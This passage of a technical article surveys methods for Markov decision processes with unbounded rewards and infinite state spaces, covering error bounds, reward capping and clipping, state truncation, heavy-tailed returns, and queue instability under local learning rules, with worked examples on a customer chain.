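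‖Vₖ − V*‖ ≤ κ‖Vₖ₋₁ − V*‖ ≤ κ‖Vₖ − Vₖ₋₁‖ + κ‖Vₖ − V*‖,

and rearranging gives

‖Vₖ − V*‖ ≤ κ/(1−κ) · ‖Vₖ − Vₖ₋₁‖.

Feng and Guo prove this bound for their game between a client and a service provider. To guarantee an error of at most ε in state s, the user can stop iterating once the product of κ/(1−κ), the last weighted change and w(s) is at most ε.

With the weight n + 10, the customer chain has κ ≈ 0.92, so the factor κ/(1−κ) is about 11.9. The weighted change at step k is exactly 0.9ᵏ⁻¹. For a business with 10 customers, the rule guarantees an error below 0.01 after 97 steps, although the true error falls below 0.01 after about 60.

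Because the bound includes w(s), it gets weaker as the business grows, and no fixed number of steps guarantees the same accuracy in every state. Feng and Guo obtain a uniform bound when the two players' payments for ending the agreement differ in only finitely many states, since the value equals the common payment everywhere else. On the customer chain, starting value iteration from the function 10n also gives a uniform bound. This function never differs from V* by more than 45, so the error after k steps is at most 45·0.9ᵏ in every state, which is below 0.01 after 80 steps.

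### Capping the rewards and raising the cap

Another way to compute V* is to cap each reward at N, solve the bounded problem, and then raise N. Bloise and colleagues show which solution this procedure selects.

Suppose no reward is negative, and let v be any non-negative solution of the original optimality equation. Value iteration on the capped problem starts at 0, which is at most v, and uses rewards no larger than the original ones. Its iterates and their limit, the value of the capped problem, therefore never exceed v. Raising the cap never lowers this value. Bloise and colleagues prove that, as the cap rises, the values converge to a solution of the original equation, which must then be the least non-negative solution. They also prove that this solution equals the best attainable discounted sum. They assume the usual continuity conditions and a finite function f with Tf ≤ f, which is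 needed only to keep the values from diverging.

If no reward is positive, the cap limits the losses instead. The capped values fall as the cap loosens, and their limit is the greatest non-positive solution. An optimal policy always exists in this case. When rewards are unbounded above, Bloise and colleagues can guarantee only policies that come arbitrarily close to the optimum, unless they add further conditions.

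For the saver whose optimality equation also has straight-line solutions, any reward cap above 0.42 gives the correct value of 4.14 at a wealth of 10, because her best plan never earns more than 0.414 in a period. In the stock example with reward −2x + y and γ = 0.9, capping the stock gave the wrong solution −2x, but capping the losses gives the correct value of 0. The counter that pays 1.12ⁿ has no finite value, so the computed value at the start keeps growing as the cap rises, from about 174 with a cap of 1.12¹⁰⁰ to about 390,000 with a cap of 1.12¹⁰⁰⁰.

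When rewards are unbounded above, this procedure selects the least solution, whereas *Do Not Blame Bellman* favours the greatest. They differ because Bloise and colleagues now reject any utility that the values of capped problems cannot approach. For ordinary discounted rewards, this leaves only the discounted sum.

### Cutting off the states

Even with capped rewards, there are infinitely many states. A program that stores one number per state must stop at some largest state, and it needs a value for the states just beyond it.

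Suppose the program keeps 0 to 10 customers and assigns the value b to a business with 11. The equations for the states it keeps have the general solution V* + αh, and the boundary value fixes α:

α = (b − V*(11))/h(11).

Any error in b therefore adds a spurious component, which at n equals the error times h(n)/h(11). This component is tiny far from the boundary because h grows so fast.

| Value assigned to 11 customers | Result for 0 | Result for 5 | Result for 10 |
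|---|---|---|---|
| 71.3 (correct) | 3.825 | 24.2 | 62.6 |
| 0 | 3.825 | 24.2 | 42.9 |
| 271 (upper bound from the weight n + 10) | 3.826 | 24.3 | 118 |
| 2.7 million (upper bound from the weight 3ⁿ + 4) | 12.8 | 1,249 | 754,000 |

Both upper bounds are valid, but the one from 3ⁿ + 4 is more than three times the true value of an empty business. Moving the boundary outwards reduces this error, because 3ⁿ grows more slowly than h. The error for an empty business falls from 9.0 to 1.4 with the boundary value at 21 customers, and to about 0.005 at 51. If the boundary value grows like 3.61ⁿ, however, the error for an empty business stays near 4.5 however many states the program keeps, and the same error remains when value iteration starts from 3.61ⁿ.

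When engineers schedule status updates, their state includes an age, such as the time since the last update, which can grow without limit. They use two simple rules for cutting it off at a boundary. *Age of Incorrect Information for Pull-Based State Estimation of General Markov Sources* (2026) considers a model that assigns zero value to everything after the boundary, in order to bound the error from the cut-off. *Age of Information Optimization for Status Updates* (2026) moves any state beyond the boundary back to the boundary. On the customer chain, sending 11 customers back to 10 gives a value of 59.2 at 10 customers, which is much closer to 62.6 than the 42.9 from a zero boundary.

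The status-update paper bounds the error from a cut-off at age A by γᴬ/(1−γ)². This form makes sense when the cost is the age itself, because a cut-off changes nothing for the first A steps after a fresh update, and then can understate the cost by at most one more unit with each further step. With γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, A must be at least 88.

### A finite mean with an infinite variance

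The methods so far require the transition probabilities. If the user can only simulate or observe the process, the simplest estimate of V(s) is the average of the discounted totals along many sampled paths. This average converges to V(s) when the absolute-value test succeeds, but the speed of convergence depends on the variance of the total.

The variance satisfies a value equation of its own. Write G for the discounted total along one random path from s, and D(s) for its variance. Under a fixed policy the first reward is certain, so all the variation comes from the next state and what follows it:

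D(s) = γ²Var(V(s′)) + γ²E[D(s′)].

*Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process* (2018) derives this from the law of total variance, and *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) credits Sobel (1982) with the related equations for the mean and second moment. The discount factor is now γ², but the "reward" γ²Var(V(s′)) can grow like the square of V.

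This leads to a stricter growth condition. Suppose |r| ≤ c·w and E[w(s′)²] ≤ m₂·w(s)² in every state. After t steps the expected square of the reward is at most c²m₂ᵗw(s)². The root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares, so

√E[G²] ≤ c·w(s)·(1 + γ√m₂ + (γ√m₂)² + …).

The right-hand side is finite if γ²m₂ < 1. This condition implies γm < 1, because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so the growth factor m is at most √m₂. The converse fails because squaring gives more weight to rare, large values of w.

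When each customer pays 1, the customer chain easily meets the condition, with γ²m₂ ≈ 0.85 for the weight n + 10. For a large business, the standard deviation of G is about 17.9, so averaging 10,000 paths gives a standard error of about 0.18.

If the business earns 3ⁿ instead of n, the value of an empty business is about 42.6, but the variance is infinite. The expected square of the reward, 9ⁿ, eventually grows by a factor of 0.25·9 + 0.75/9 ≈ 2.33 per step, and multiplying by γ² = 0.81 gives 1.89, which exceeds 1. For rewards of λⁿ, the mean is finite up to λ ≈ 3.61, and the variance only up to about 2.06.

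The same calculation with other powers shows that G has finite moments only up to order about 1.2. Halving the typical error of an average takes roughly 64 times as many paths, compared with 4 times when the variance is finite. The sample standard deviation is always finite, so it can't be used to reliably detect that the true variance is infinite.

### What the learning guarantees assume

Temporal difference learning, or TD learning, doesn't wait for a whole path. After a move from s to s′ it adds a small multiple of

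r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

to its estimate of V(s). Rawat contrasts this with value iteration, which updates every state in each sweep and uses exact expectations. Replacing the rest of the path with an estimate also reduces the variance. *A Greedy Approach to Adapting the Trace Parameter for Temporal Difference Learning* (2016) notes that targets built from longer stretches of a path can have infinite variance when the data come from a different policy. A target that uses one reward and a finite estimate of the next value avoids this.

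Temporal difference (TD) learning can fail when the rewards have infinite variance. In *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2023) ran it on a chain with 64 states and γ = 0.9, adding noise with a finite mean and infinite variance to the rewards. The average error failed to shrink and sometimes grew, even with small steps and with estimates that were averaged and kept within a fixed range. Their remedy skips any update larger than a threshold, and raises the threshold over time so that the resulting bias disappears. If the rewards have a finite moment of order 1 + p, with p between 0 and 1, the mean squared error after T steps is then at most of order T^(−p/(1+p)). The theorem still requires finitely many states and average rewards between −1 and 1, so it does not cover rewards whose average grows with the state.

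*Quantile of Means* (2026) relaxes the conditions for a different guarantee, a limit on the total loss from acting before one knows the best policy. The limit still holds, up to a constant factor, for non-negative losses with finite variance if the expected loss over an episode of H steps is at most H under every policy.

Learning values is harder with infinitely many states. Haque and Maguluri (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Unbounded Markovian Noise*, report that most proofs of reinforcement learning's accuracy after a given number of steps rely on either finitely many states or bounded rewards. They allow infinitely many states and unbounded rewards for TD learning under a fixed policy, with values estimated as weighted sums of chosen features of the state. The mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/k after k steps, provided that the chain settles into a stationary distribution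 and the quantities that drive the updates have finite second moments that stay bounded over time. On the customer chain, rewards of n meet the second-moment requirement, but rewards of 3ⁿ do not.

Their TD result concerns the long-run average reward, not the discounted sum, and their result for discounted Q-learning assumes finitely many states. They advise against truncating a queue because this changes its stationary distribution and may change the best policy. Instead, they limit the size of the feature weights, which doesn't change the answer if the limit is large enough.

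Zhan and Jin (2025), in *Learning-Based Cost-Aware Defense of Parallel Server Systems against Malicious Attacks*, study a discounted problem with unbounded queues and costs, in which an attacker tries to misroute jobs and a defender protects the routing at a cost. A form of Q-learning with weighted features converges with probability one to an approximate solution within the span of the features, provided that the policy used to collect the data keeps the queues stable. In their simulations, the average error was between 4.3% and 8.2%. They say that earlier results for unbounded rewards mostly needed restrictive assumptions, such as rapidly shrinking discount factors or linear transitions.

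### Clipping and rescaling rewards

Many practitioners avoid large rewards by changing them. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), the highest possible scores in Atari video games range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced a learning program that used the same settings for several games and, during training, replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. The paper warned that this made large rewards indistinguishable from small ones to the program.

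Clipping uses a fixed cap, unlike the rising cap of Bloise and colleagues, so the program solves a different problem from the original. On the customer chain, clipping makes every non-empty business earn 1 per step. Growing from 10 to 20 customers then adds about 0.95 to the clipped value, but about 94 to the true value. An owner who learned from clipped rewards would pay almost nothing to grow. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) gives an example from the game Ms. Pac-Man, where clipping assigns the same reward to eating a pellet, worth 25 points, and eating a ghost, worth at least 100.

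When all nonzero rewards exceed 1, the new objective is the frequency of rewards instead of their sum, as *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes it. Optimizing it can still produce good play because, as *Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains, collecting many rewards of any size happens to be a good strategy in many Atari games. This comes from how those games are designed, and there is no reason to expect the same of queues or firms.

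Dividing all rewards by the same positive constant divides every value by that constant and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* proposes Pop-Art, which adjusts the scale during learning and corrects the program's existing estimates to match. Pop-Art keeps updates manageable in size without clipping, but unbounded rewards remain unbounded after division by any constant.

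A nonlinear rescaling is less innocent. *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) leaves the rewards alone and compresses the values with

h(z) = sign(z)·(√(|z|+1) − 1) + εz,

where ε is a small constant. If nothing is random, undoing the compression recovers the true value. With random outcomes, the program averages compressed values, and the answer changes. Take a fair coin toss for 0 or 99 and ignore ε. The compressed prizes are 0 and 9, their average is 4.5, and undoing the compression gives 29.25 instead of 49.5. The program therefore behaves as if it disliked risk.

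### Queues that grow while a program learns

Learning can fail on an infinite state space even when the rewards are bounded and left unchanged. *On the instability of local learning algorithms* (Ayesta, Foss and colleagues, 2025) studies local learning rules in systems of two queues with two actions, "red" and "green". A local rule stores numbers for each state, initially the same in every state. It uses the current state's numbers to choose an action, then updates them using only the latest transition. Ordinary Q-learning is a local rule if the cost depends only on how the state changes.

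In the load-balancing model, jobs arrive at rate 1.5 and a dispatcher assigns each one to a queue. While both queues have jobs, the first completes them at rate 0.1 and the second at rate 0.35. When either queue is empty, the other completes jobs at rate 10.8. Choosing green sends 80% of jobs to the first queue. The second then receives jobs at rate 0.3, slightly less than it can handle, so it eventually empties and the first queue drains quickly. Choosing red sends only 45% to the first queue, and both queues grow. Choosing red more than about 9.5% of the time overloads the second queue as well as the first.

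If Q-learning starts with all its estimates at zero, both actions have the same estimate in a new state, so it picks red half the time. This tends to make the queues longer, which leads to more new states. There it again picks red half the time, because what it has learned about shorter queues doesn't carry over.

Ayesta and colleagues prove that when the probability of choosing red on a first visit lies in a certain range, every local rule is unstable, meaning that the queues can grow without limit and never return. They first remove the boundaries at zero and show that the two queues then each grow at a constant average rate. In the original system, there is a positive probability that neither queue ever empties again, in which case the system behaves from then on like the one without boundaries. As γ approaches 1, the discounted cost of the local rule grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ), while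 the cost of always choosing green stays bounded.

In another of their examples, each action is safe when used alone. A single server chooses which of two queues to serve, and works faster when one of them is empty. Always favouring the same queue soon empties it, and the server then works fast enough to keep the other from growing without limit. Mixing the two choices can leave both queues growing, so the faster service never starts.

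The value equation does not cause the problem here. The cost in the theorem is the change in the total number of jobs, which is at most 1 in absolute value, so the discounted equation has exactly one bounded solution. Some of the simulations use the total number of jobs as the cost instead. This cost is unbounded, but the total rises by at most 1 per step, so the total plus a large enough constant works as a weight function, and the solution is unique among functions bounded in absolute value by a constant multiple of that weight.

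The simulations followed 1,000 load-balancing runs for 10,000 steps each. Ayesta and colleagues tried both costs, each with a fixed and a shrinking step size. The average queue length kept growing in all four combinations, with indistinguishable curves, but levelled off under the green policy. These runs are weaker evidence than the theorem because the program used a discount factor of only 0.1, a choice the theorem doesn't depend on. While both queues have jobs, red and green have the same expected immediate effect on the total queue length, so a program that discounts the future this heavily has little to learn from when the queues are long.

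Ayesta and colleagues conclude that local rules on infinite state spaces need a good starting point, and leave finding one to future work. Zhan and Jin's method avoids the problem because its data come from a policy that keeps the queues stable, and because it uses features to generalize from visited states to unvisited ones.
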